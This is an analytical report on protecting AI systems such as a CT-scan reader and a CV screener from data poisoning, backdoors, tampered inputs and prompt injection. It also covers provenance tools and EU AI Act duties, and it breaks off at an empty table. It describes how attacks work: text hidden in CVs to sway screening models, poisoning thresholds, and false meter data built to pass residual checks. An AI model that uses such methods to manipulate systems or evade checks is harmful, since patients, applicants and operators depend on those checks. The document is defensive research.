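Clause 5.2.4 of ETSI's baseline standard, on documentation, requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can "verify the authenticity of the components". A hash alone cannot do that, because it proves only that two files are the same. The recipient also has to get the hash from a trustworthy source, preferably with a signature, and the clause does not mention signatures.

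ETSI also requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. A developer who learns that attackers controlled a website during a certain week can then check whether it collected anything from the site at that time.

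The recorded address and time do not show what the developer received, since a website can change within minutes or show different pages to different visitors. Keeping a hash of each download would take little extra work and let investigators determine whether the developer received a poisoned page, at least when they have a copy of that page to compare. Hashes would also make the record more useful to a manufacturer that must document the origin of its data under the AI Act.

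### How good are the tools, and who uses them?

Tools for signing models are ready for everyday use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published OMS, a format that covers weights, settings and datasets in one manifest and works with several kinds of key. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried out a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. A signature added at upload cannot reveal changes made to the model earlier.

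Publishers can also use Sigstore, a free signing service, so they don't have to manage a long-lived key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, publishers log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate. The service then records the signature in a public log, which shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) found through interviews that several major software projects had adopted Sigstore even though users still had trouble with it.

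Few figures exist on how many models are signed. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. That figure is old and concerns a different kind of signature from OMS. A count of signed models also would not measure how many customers check the signatures.

Records of training data are worse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found a declared training dataset for 7.1%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which counted only models with more than 100 downloads, found a named dataset for 39%. Even a named dataset may not help a security officer much, because the name does not identify the exact version that the developer used.

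The technology for better records exists. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift from editable logs to records linked by hashes. One system in the review, LIFEDATA, uses version-control software to track a changing dataset along with its labels and information about the people who added them. A manufacturer could use a similar system for its CT scans without any new cryptography. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that combines public logs with trusted hardware to record a model's history from training to use. Such hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which data, so the record depends less on the honesty of the engineer who started the run.

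For photographs and other media, the main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest that describes the file's origin and any edits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and Adobe has built C2PA into its software. But its use is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, so a missing manifest is no reason to suspect a picture.

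*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that C2PA guarantees less than its promoters suggest. C2PA lets software detect changes to the manifest and to certain parts of the file, but not to the rest of the file. Security also depends on the device. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance unless it has a secure enclave to protect the signing process. Version 2.3 of C2PA introduced security levels for certificates, which should help software distinguish well-protected devices from poorly protected ones.

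C2PA would add little to a CT scan, which can already carry DICOM signatures. It might help a service that assesses photographs of moles, if the photographs arrive with their manifests intact. C2PA also works with PDF files, so an applicant could sign a CV, but the signature would cover any text the applicant had hidden in it along with the rest.

### Old data, lost metadata, stolen keys and unsigned sources

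Most of a manufacturer's training scans may be older than its provenance system. Signing an old scan now proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Where old signatures exist, they may be weak. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes modernising DICOM's signature rules, which still allow SHA-1. Researchers showed in 2017 that they could create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The draft leaves open how products should deal with "decades of old signatures".

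Scans can lose a valid signature through routine processing as well as anonymisation. The draft includes a warning that systems may rearrange compressed pixel data and invalidate a signature. If this happens every day, staff will probably start to ignore failed checks, as they do other false alarms. Rejecting every scan that fails is not a good answer either, because a radiologist may need one urgently.

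A thief with a stolen private key can sign anything in the owner's name, and every check will succeed. CoSAI therefore favours certificates that expire quickly. It cites the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of a leaked key, but the attackers inserted their code before the company signed it, so protecting the key better would not have stopped them. Short-lived certificates shift part of the risk to the publisher's account, since anyone who takes it over can obtain a genuine certificate. A public log at least gives the owner a chance to notice signatures they did not make.

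Withdrawing trust from a signing key is difficult. Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued for the Z6 III's signing function, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the revocation won't fully work until the software people use to check signatures also changes. A hospital would face the same difficulty with a stolen scanner key, and would also have to decide what to do with years of genuine scans signed with that key.

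Many sources do not sign their data. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports on an internet search for medical imaging systems in January 2026. After removing decoys and other false hits, the researchers found 3,979 systems that used no encryption and accepted connections without verifying who was connecting. They only tested the connection and did not try to read or store images, but they point out that attackers can insert falsified records where a system does not check permissions. About half of the systems showed no sign of maintenance over five months. If a hospital exports scans from such a system and signs the manifest, it may be vouching for files that an attacker inserted.

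Job applicants do not normally sign their CVs digitally, and an employer could hardly require them to. The employer can hash each CV on arrival, but the hash would only reveal changes made after that.

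## Which controls work against data that is authentic but hostile?

A CV with hidden instructions or a deliberately mislabelled scan can pass every check of its origin. Controls against such data have to examine its content, make the model less sensitive to it, or limit the damage when it gets through.

### Format and range checks

The simplest control is a set of fixed rules about what a record may look like. A CT reader can reject a file with missing slices, an impossible slice thickness or pixel values outside the scanner's range. These rules stop corrupt files and crude tampering, but a scan with an erased tumour passes them all.

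Format rules are more useful for CVs, because hiding text leaves traces in the file. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for hidden text in real CVs with a detector that measures the size and colour of each piece of text and how much ink it leaves on the displayed page. About 2% of CVs fail these rules, and a language model then judges whether the text in those CVs was hidden on purpose. The detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs $0.0001 per CV, and manual checks suggest that 86% of its alarms are real. The false alarms mostly come from decorative text and watermark fragments.

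The second detector shows a vision-language model the displayed page and the extracted text, and asks it how they differ. About 93% of its alarms are correct, though it sometimes reports visible text as hidden. It costs 134 times as much as the first detector, but that is still only 1.3 cents per CV.

If a check raises an alarm about an application, the employer can give the model only the text that a recruiter would see, as *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) proposes, instead of rejecting the applicant. An innocent applicant with a stray watermark is then not penalised, and anyone who still wants to influence the model has to use text that the recruiter would also see.

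### Filters for unusual and duplicate records

Filters compare each record with the rest of the data. CISA and its partners recommend removing statistical outliers before every training run, along with duplicates and near-duplicates. They call filtering malicious data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

Even a very good filter produces mostly false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A developer runs it on a million records, of which 250 are poisoned. It flags about 238 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones, and misses about 12 poisoned ones. The share of alarms that are real is

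238 / (238 + 10,000) ≈ 2.3%.

A reviewer would have to check about 43 flagged records to find one poisoned record. At a minute each, checking all the flagged records would take 171 hours. A developer with plenty of web text could delete everything the filter flags and lose 1% of the data. Doing the same with CT scans is riskier, because the unusual scans may include the rare tumours that the model most needs to learn.

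The 12 missed records might not matter, because Souly and colleagues could plant a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Their result does not apply to every attack, though, and few real filters catch 95% of poisoned records.

A second filter can reduce the false alarms if it makes different mistakes. If it is as good as the first, and the developer acts only when both flag a record, about 226 poisoned and 100 clean records remain flagged. That means 69% of the flagged records are poisoned, but 24 poisoned records get through. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues saw a similar benefit with their two detectors. They checked 100 CVs that both had flagged, and all contained hidden text. Among the CVs they checked that only one had flagged, the share was 60% for one detector and 48% for the other.

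General-purpose detectors did badly on the same CVs. In a test on 10,000 CVs, DataSentinel found 87 of the 100 that contained hidden text, but it flagged more than 90% of all the CVs, so it did about as well as picking them at random. Two others, PromptArmor and PromptGuard, found seven and five. They look for instructions, but most applicants who hide text use keywords.

Filters for poisoned training text have mixed results too. Many use perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text is harder to predict than normal text. *BhashaGuard* (2026) tested such a filter on Hindi text and reports that it lowered the success rate of one of its two attacks with every model and dataset. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an ordinary text-quality classifier rated all the poisoned texts as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

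Other poisoned text looks too normal for these filters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter set to allow 5% false alarms caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The poisoned examples there were easier to predict than the clean ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) examined six defences that work on the data and concludes that poisoning can survive them.

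### Robust training, adversarial training and guarantees

Robust training limits how much any one record can influence the model. In the crude CV screener described earlier, two poisoned ratings lowered the average, and so every applicant's score, from 6 to 5. The median would have stayed at 6, but it would also have stayed there if the two low ratings had come from honest recruiters with good reasons for giving a 1.

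The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that select reliable examples or reduce the effect of suspicious ones during training. These methods require access to the training process, which the vendor of a CV screener does not have if it downloads a finished model.

CISA and its partners also suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. That advice now looks doubtful for backdoors, since Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data.

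Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated inputs. During training, the developer searches for the small change δ that does the most harm to each example, and adjusts the parameters to make

the average of the largest ℓ(f(x + δ, θ), y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

as small as possible. The search makes training much slower, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually suffers. The model learns to resist the kinds of change the developer included, and perhaps no others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models that developers train to resist prompt injection.

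A few methods come with a mathematical guarantee, usually called a certificate. For poisoning, a developer can obtain one by splitting the training data into separate groups, training a model on each and combining their predictions by vote. Each added poisoned example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by more than 2p votes, adding p poisoned examples cannot overturn it.

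This protection reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. To withstand 250 poisoned scans, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 100,000 scans were divided among 501 models, each model would learn from about 200, and many of those scans would show no tumour.

For manipulated inputs, a developer can add random noise to many copies of a scan and use the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gives that answer, no change smaller than

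R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. (The developer has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.)

Changing each of 262,144 pixels by 0.001, as in the earlier example, makes a change of total size 0.51. If 90% of the noisy copies agree, R is 1.28σ, so covering that change requires noise with σ = 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise that strong would probably hide a small tumour. The guarantee also covers only whether the model's output stays the same, and that output may be wrong. The guarantee does not help if an intruder redraws part of the scan.

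### Testing for triggers and backdoors

If testers know a trigger, they can add it to ordinary inputs and see what the model does. Otherwise they have to search for it. One approach finds, for each label, the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to almost any input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

Such a search suits an image classifier with many labels. A model that reads CT scans and outputs only "tumour" or "no tumour" has just two labels to compare, and a language model has too many possible trigger phrases to test them all. According to the survey, tests of finished models also generally need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A search that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of trigger it covered.

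A manufacturer can also keep a private set of test scans that the people who prepare the training data cannot change, and use it to compare each new model with the previous one. This comparison will not detect a hidden trigger, but it may reveal poisoning that affects ordinary scans, especially if the manufacturer checks results separately for each tumour type and hospital.

### Separating instructions from documents

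A simple defence against prompt injection puts markers around the CV and tells the language model never to follow instructions between them. Barach tested this on 104 artificial documents, using a simulated screener that he had programmed to ignore instructions between the markers. The defence stopped every attack, which shows that the software places the markers correctly but is little evidence that a real model would ignore the instructions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tried a similar marking method on real models and found it insufficient.

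*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on 13 datasets. The table shows five of these defences. Usefulness is the average score on the intended tasks when nobody attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Usefulness | Success of plain injected instructions | Success of several tricks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 56% | 72% |
| PISanitizer | Cleans the text before the model reads it | 74% | 11% | 4% |
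| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 58% | 4% | 7% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove instructions | 74% | 50% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Blocks the answer if a classifier detects an injection | 72% | 27% | 22% |
| Attention Tracker | Blocks the answer if it detects an injection | 15% | 0% | 0% |

PISanitizer did best overall, though Geng also helped to develop it. Attention Tracker stopped every attack in these two columns, but it also blocked most legitimate work. A vendor that advertises only a low attack success rate therefore omits how much legitimate work its product blocks.

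Results for the same defence vary a lot between tests. In a small comparison in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), PromptArmor and another filter each let 7.5% of attacks succeed, but PromptArmor kept 90% usefulness and the other filter only 40%. Without a defence, no attack succeeded on the existing test cases selected for that comparison, but 17.5% succeeded on newly written ones. An employer would learn more from testing a defence on its own job advertisements and CVs than from a published score.

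None of these defences deals well with false statements. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions, and 81% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. With seven of the eight defences, between 44% and 82% succeeded. The eighth, Attention Tracker, gave no useful answers on that dataset even without an attack. If someone plants a false job requirement among the documents that a CV screener consults, controlling who can add documents will probably help more than searching them for instructions.

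### Limiting what the system may do

Security engineers can also assume that the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction, and restrict what happens next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) traces this idea to integrity rules from the 1970s. Under these rules, a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise actions that require trusted data. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks every action against fixed rules. The monitor does not use a language model to decide, so hostile instructions cannot override those rules.

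A CV screener needs to read one application and store one score. It does not need to send emails, open other applications or edit the job requirements, so the monitor can block those actions. Giving a program only the permissions its task requires is called least privilege.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool, with a small open model. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. *Progent* (2025) reports that hand-written rules can provably reduce the rate to zero on its own test. It also reports that blocking whole tools is too crude, because this either stops legitimate work or leaves a dangerous tool fully available. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), a deceived model made 2,095 calls to functions it had no permission to use, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocked all of them.

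Checks on outputs can be just as strict. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. The only defense that prevented every leak was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. This method would not catch an undeserved score, because a program cannot search for one as it can for a known password.

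In both examples, the main weakness of these limits is that the monitor has to let the system do its job. It must allow the CV screener to score applicants and the CT reader to mark tumours, so it also allows the wrong scores and missed tumours that manipulation causes.

Limits also interfere with legitimate work. Narisetty and colleagues cite a result in which a model using CaMeL, a particularly strict system, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it, and used almost three times as much text. When Li and colleagues tested ten defences of various kinds on 60 open-ended tasks, almost all either were too weak or blocked too much. The defences had looked better on an older test because only 6 of its 97 tasks required the model to change its plan along the way. A CV screener repeats the same narrow task, so strict limits should affect it less than they would a general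 assistant.

Filters and specially trained models generally fail much more often when attackers adapt to them than they do in fixed tests. Limits enforced outside the model have held up better against adaptive attackers, though they have had little testing so far.

### Cross-checking against a second source

A system can compare a record with other information and raise an alarm if the two conflict. Power engineers have relied on this method for decades, and their experience shows how an attacker can defeat it.

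A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network, x, from meter readings, z. In a simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes the grid and e is measurement error. From the readings, the centre calculates the best estimate x̂ and then the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. A large residual suggests a faulty meter.

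Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check misses any false data of the form a = Hc. Adding Hc to the readings shifts the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is exactly the same as before, however large c is.

Suppose two meters measure the same power flow of 100 megawatts. The control centre uses the average of their readings as its estimate and raises an alarm if either reading differs from that estimate by more than 1 megawatt.

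| Situation | Readings | Estimate | Differences | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.2 and 99.8 | 100 | +0.2 and −0.2 | No |
| One false reading | 110.2 and 99.8 | 105 | +5.2 and −5.2 | Yes |
| Two matching false readings | 110.2 and 109.8 | 110 | +0.2 and −0.2 | No |

The attacker must know how the grid is configured and be able to change the right meters, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. In their simulation of a grid with 1,122 meters, changing four was enough to introduce some undetected error, though altering specific quantities of the attacker's choice generally required changing more meters. They used the simplified model, but *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual checks can also fail in the more realistic nonlinear model.

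Protecting some meters can restore detection. In the example, if the attacker cannot change the second meter, any large change to the first raises an alarm. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The set must determine the whole state of the grid, so it needs at least one measurement for each unknown quantity. One protected meter is enough for two meters that measure the same thing, but the simulated grid has about 300 unknowns, so it would need about 300 protected meters, more than a quarter of the total. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers methods for choosing which measurements to protect and where to add secure sensors.

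Hospitals and employers can also check data against independent sources. A hospital can compare a CT scan with an earlier one from a separately protected archive, and an employer can confirm details of a CV directly with a university. These sources are harder for an attacker to change. A second CT reader that examines the same altered file is not independent, and neither is an online profile written by the applicant. Independent checks take time, so an employer might make them only for shortlisted candidates. A disagreement between sources is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering, since a tumour that is absent from last year's scan may have developed since then.

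### Human review

Human reviewers can judge context that a filter misses, but they may not be able to see the manipulation. CISA and its partners warn that subtle edits to training data can look valid to reviewers. In a hospital, review works best if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the CT reader's marks, though even then the radiologist will not see a tumour that has been erased from the scan.

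Reviewers therefore need information that the attacker has not shaped. For a CV, the software could show the recruiter the extracted text next to the displayed page and highlight the differences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that flagged CVs were quick to check because the detectors pointed to the suspicious passage. Unflagged CVs took more work because someone had to compare the whole text with the page.

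### Returning to a known good model

If manipulated data has already changed a model, the operator can go back to an earlier version. The manufacturer has to keep that version along with its settings, test results and a record of its training data. Good provenance records help identify the last version that the poisoned data did not reach. CISA and its partners also recommend testing again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, which gives the manufacturer more tested versions to return to.

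An older version is known to be good only to the extent that it was tested. If poisoned scans entered the database two years ago, last month's model may be just as bad as the current one, and the manufacturer has to go back further or retrain without those scans. A much older model may perform poorly on images from new scanners. The hospital then has to decide whether to use it anyway or have radiologists work without the CT reader for a while.

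Restoring a system does not correct the results it has already produced, so the hospital still needs to have the affected scans reread, and the employer needs to reconsider the applicants it turned down.

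## Who must control each data flow, and who must act when one is manipulated?

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the data used to develop a high-risk system and the deployer responsible for its own use of the system. Companies that supply the provider with models or services have duties mainly through their contracts with the provider. The ability to respond to manipulation is similarly divided. If an AI system that reads CT scans is manipulated, its manufacturer can go back to an earlier model, but only the hospital can have its patients' scans reread.

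### Duties for each data flow

| Data flow | Who has the duty | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and testing data | Provider | Manage collection and record origin (Article 10(2)(b)); make the data as complete and free of errors as possible (10(3)); describe it in the technical documentation (11 and Annex IV); have procedures for handling it (17(1)(f)) |
| Fine-tuning data | Provider, or a deployer whose changes make it the provider (25(1)) | The same as for training data |
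| Pre-trained components | Provider and supplier | Agree in writing on information, technical access and help (25(4)), with an exception for some open-source suppliers |
| Live inputs and retrieved documents | Provider | Build in logging (12); tell deployers what input data the system needs, where appropriate, and what level of cybersecurity to expect (13(3)) |
| Live inputs and retrieved documents | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use (26(1)); ensure that input data under its control is relevant and representative (26(4)); monitor the system (26(5)); keep the logs it controls (26(6)) |
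| Outputs fed back into training | Whoever is the provider of the retrained system | The same as for training data, with particular attention to bias from feedback (10(2)(f)) |

The rows for live inputs also cover retrieved documents, because the Act defines input data as anything the system receives or acquires and bases its output on.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a convenient comparison of the old and new wording of these articles. But it marks deletions only by colour, so Article 10(5) looks as if it were still in force in a plain-text copy. The European Parliament and Council deleted that paragraph in July and moved its rules on sensitive personal data to Article 4a. They also dropped Article 72(3)'s plan for a binding template for monitoring products after sale. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to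 publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

Article 10(2)(b) does not specify how precisely a provider must record the origin of its data. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation should cover the data's provenance and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. A manufacturer that records only "lung scans from twelve European hospitals" might satisfy an assessor, but after a break-in at one of the hospitals, it would need to know which scans came from there. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, so a detailed record would still be useful long after training.

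Article 17(1)(f) is the most useful provision for a security officer. It requires written procedures for acquiring, labelling, filtering and storing data, and for anything else the provider does with data before the system goes on sale. These procedures can include a rule that nobody changes training labels on their own, whereas Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Article 17 allows smaller companies simpler procedures, as long as they ensure compliance.

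The logging rules give the provider more discretion. Under Article 12, the system must record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include input data that led to a match. A CT reader's log might comply by recording the time and result of each analysis. The log would be much more useful if it also recorded a hash of each scan, because investigators could then check whether the archived file is the one the CT reader analysed.

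Responsibility can also move between organisations. A hospital that retrains its CT reader on its own scans becomes the provider if the retraining counts as a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the manufacturer did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The hospital then takes on all the duties for training data, and the manufacturer has to help it with documentation and technical access. If the manufacturer did plan for local retraining, it normally remains the provider and answers for data it may never see. The hospital and the manufacturer would be wise to agree by contract who may add scans and who checks them.

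The Commission could still reduce the manufacturer's duties, because its new power to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products such as medical devices also covers Articles 17 to 25. That power does not cover Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to reduce the hospital's duties as deployer.

### Suppliers and the open-source exception

Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment extended this rule to AI models and made breaches of it subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not specify what security terms the agreement must contain. A manufacturer might ask a labelling firm for signed labels, a second reading of a sample, and notice within a day of any break-in.

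The list covers systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, but does not mention data sets. A labelling firm provides a service, so the rule applies to it. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a hospital that only hands over scans. It might if training data counts as a "component" of the CT reader, but the Act normally uses that word for parts of a product and refers to data sets by name. A careful manufacturer will want an agreement with the hospital anyway, because the manufacturer is responsible for the scans under Article 10.

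The fines may not apply to every supplier either. The new provision covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies parts or services. The developer of a general-purpose model is itself a provider. A labelling firm is probably neither a provider nor an operator, so if it refuses to sign an agreement, the manufacturer may be the only one at risk of a fine.

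Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence need no written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exception covers a small open-source model that outlines lungs on a CT scan, and probably the adapters that vendors download to specialise a language model. It does not cover the language model itself, so a CV screener's vendor that downloads one from a hub needs a written agreement with the model's publisher.

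It is hard to see how this would work, since a model may be downloaded a million times and its publisher may not know who the vendor is. The licence is a sort of written agreement, but open-source licences usually disclaim all responsibility and promise no help. Article 53 also seems to conflict with such a requirement, because it exempts most publishers of open-source general-purpose models from documenting them for companies that build on them. Until the Commission or a court resolves this, a vendor that wants to be safe can choose a publisher that offers a contract, or pay a company to support the open model and answer questions about it.

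Article 10 may also make the vendor responsible for the data used to train the language model. Read literally, the Act's definition of training data includes the web text on which the publisher trained the original model, so the vendor would have to vouch for trillions of words it has never seen. A narrower reading would limit Article 10 to the data the vendor itself uses. This is more workable, but it would exempt the product's largest dataset from the data quality rules for high-risk systems.

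### Does Article 10 cover deliberate tampering?

Article 10 does not mention attacks, but it can cover their results, depending on what the attacker changed. If an intruder relabels tumour scans as healthy, the new labels are errors, and Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". If the intruder deletes the scans of a rare tumour, the dataset is incomplete. The provider has to deal with both problems, even if it never finds out that they were deliberate.

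In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, and a few hundred altered images among 100,000 barely affect the dataset's statistics. The dataset could meet every quality criterion in Article 10(3) and still create a backdoor in a model trained on it. One could call the altered pixels errors, but someone checking data quality would have no reason to look for them.

The best argument for a wider reading is Article 10(2)(h), which requires providers to identify shortcomings in the data "that prevent compliance with this Regulation". Poisoned data can prevent compliance with Article 15, so finding it would be part of data governance too. Article 4a supports a narrower reading. It requires strict controls and a record of who had access, but only for sensitive personal data that a provider uses to detect and correct bias. The general rules in Article 10 contain no similar requirement, which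 suggests that lawmakers did not intend them to cover access control.

Article 10 seems to cover damaged data, whether the damage is accidental or deliberate, while Article 15(5) creates the duty to defend against attackers. A provider that relies on its data-quality programme to meet both duties will probably miss attacks designed to pass quality checks. But some work can serve both duties, such as a second reading of labels, which catches a radiologist's mistakes as well as some of an intruder's changes.

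### Deployers owe relevant data, not untampered data

Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls the data. Manipulated data can meet both criteria. A lung scan from which someone has erased a tumour is still relevant to a system that reads lung CT scans. If an intruder alters 20 of the 40,000 scans that a hospital takes in a year, the other 99.95% are as representative as before.

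Calling an altered scan irrelevant because it no longer shows the patient's actual lungs would stretch the meaning of "relevant". Articles 10(3) and 26(4) both use "relevant" and "representative", but only Article 10(3) adds "free of errors". Leaving that phrase out of Article 26(4) makes some sense, because a hospital cannot guarantee that every scan is free of noise and artefacts. It also means that the Act has no express rule that deployers must protect inputs against tampering.

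A deployer's duty to secure inputs therefore depends on the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires it to follow, and on other laws such as the NIS2 Directive and the GDPR. If the CT reader's instructions require an encrypted connection to the archive and the hospital does not set one up, the hospital breaches the AI Act. If the instructions do not mention encryption, a hospital that sends scans unprotected may breach another law, but probably not the AI Act.

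Much therefore depends on the manufacturer's instructions. Article 13(3) requires them to state the level of cybersecurity for which the manufacturer tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. An unencrypted hospital network is surely foreseeable after the hospital experiment by Mirsky and colleagues. The instructions must specify input data only "when appropriate", but a manufacturer that knows its product cannot detect altered scans would find it hard to argue that such specifications are inappropriate.

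Article 9(5) limits how far manufacturers can rely on an instruction such as "the hospital must ensure that all scans are unaltered". It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use other safeguards and information for the risks that remain. If a CT reader could check DICOM signatures but does not, an instruction in the manual would not make it compliant.

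The employer is in a weaker position than the hospital because it does not control what applicants write. It does control the upload form, the file formats it accepts and the store of job requirements that the CV screener consults. Useful instructions would specify who should be able to edit that store and state that the employer should pass on only the text that a recruiter could see.

### An altered scan, from detection to correction

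Suppose a large hospital uses a type of CT reader that first went on sale after August 2028, so the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. An intruder on the hospital's network has been altering scans on their way to the archive. The hospital must also follow the NIS2 Directive, which covers the security of organisations in sectors such as health, and the GDPR, which protects personal data.

| Time | What happens | Rule |
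|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 November 2028, 09:00 | A radiologist notices that a tumour on another hospital's recent scan of a patient is missing from her own hospital's scan, and that the CT reader marked nothing | Monitoring (AI Act, Article 26(5)) |
| Monday, 14:00 | Security staff compare the archived scan with a copy still on the scanner and find that the pixels differ | The NIS2 and GDPR deadlines start |
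| Monday, 14:30 | The hospital stops using the CT reader | Suspension (Article 26(5)) |
| Monday, 15:00 | The hospital phones the manufacturer, then informs the market surveillance authority | Notice (Article 26(5)) |
| Tuesday 7 November, by 14:00 | The hospital sends an early warning to the national incident response team or authority | NIS2 |
| Thursday 9 November, by 14:00 | The hospital sends that body a full notification and notifies the data protection authority | NIS2 and GDPR |
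| The following weeks | The hospital restores scans, rereads them and secures the connection; the manufacturer investigates and corrects its product if necessary | Corrective action (Article 20) and the hospital's other duties |
| By 9 December | The hospital sends its final report, if it made the full notification on 9 November | NIS2 |

The AI Act's suspension rule fits this case badly. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it "in accordance with the instructions" may present a risk. If the hospital ignored an instruction to encrypt the connection, it was not following the instructions, so the rule, read literally, does not apply, although it would be perverse to keep using the CT reader for that reason. Suspending the reader alone also does not protect patients, because radiologists who open the same altered scans will miss the same tumours. The hospital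 must also stop relying on the archive and read new scans directly from the scanner until it has secured the connection.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Informing the provider first makes sense because it may have hundreds of other customers with the same weakness. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties.

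The first step in correcting the problem is to find the other altered scans. The scanner may keep copies for only a few days or weeks, so for older scans the hospital has to look for other evidence or invite patients back. Logs may help, but the AI Act only requires hospitals and manufacturers to keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A patient with a small lung nodule might not have another scan for a year, so there is reason to keep the logs longer.

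If the CT reader presents a risk, the manufacturer must investigate with the hospital, and if the product does not comply with the Act, the manufacturer must take corrective action. It might release an update that refuses unencrypted connections, or add a warning to the instructions. After reporting a serious incident, the manufacturer must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes (Article 73(6)). The hospital should likewise keep the altered scans rather than overwrite them with the originals.

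If someone had poisoned the training data, most of this work would fall to the manufacturer. The hospital would see only that the CT reader misses certain tumours, and comparing files would not reveal the poisoning because the hospital's scans would be genuine. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The manufacturer might therefore notice a pattern in ten unexplained misses across five hospitals, when each hospital has seen only two and might not notice a problem.

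### Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
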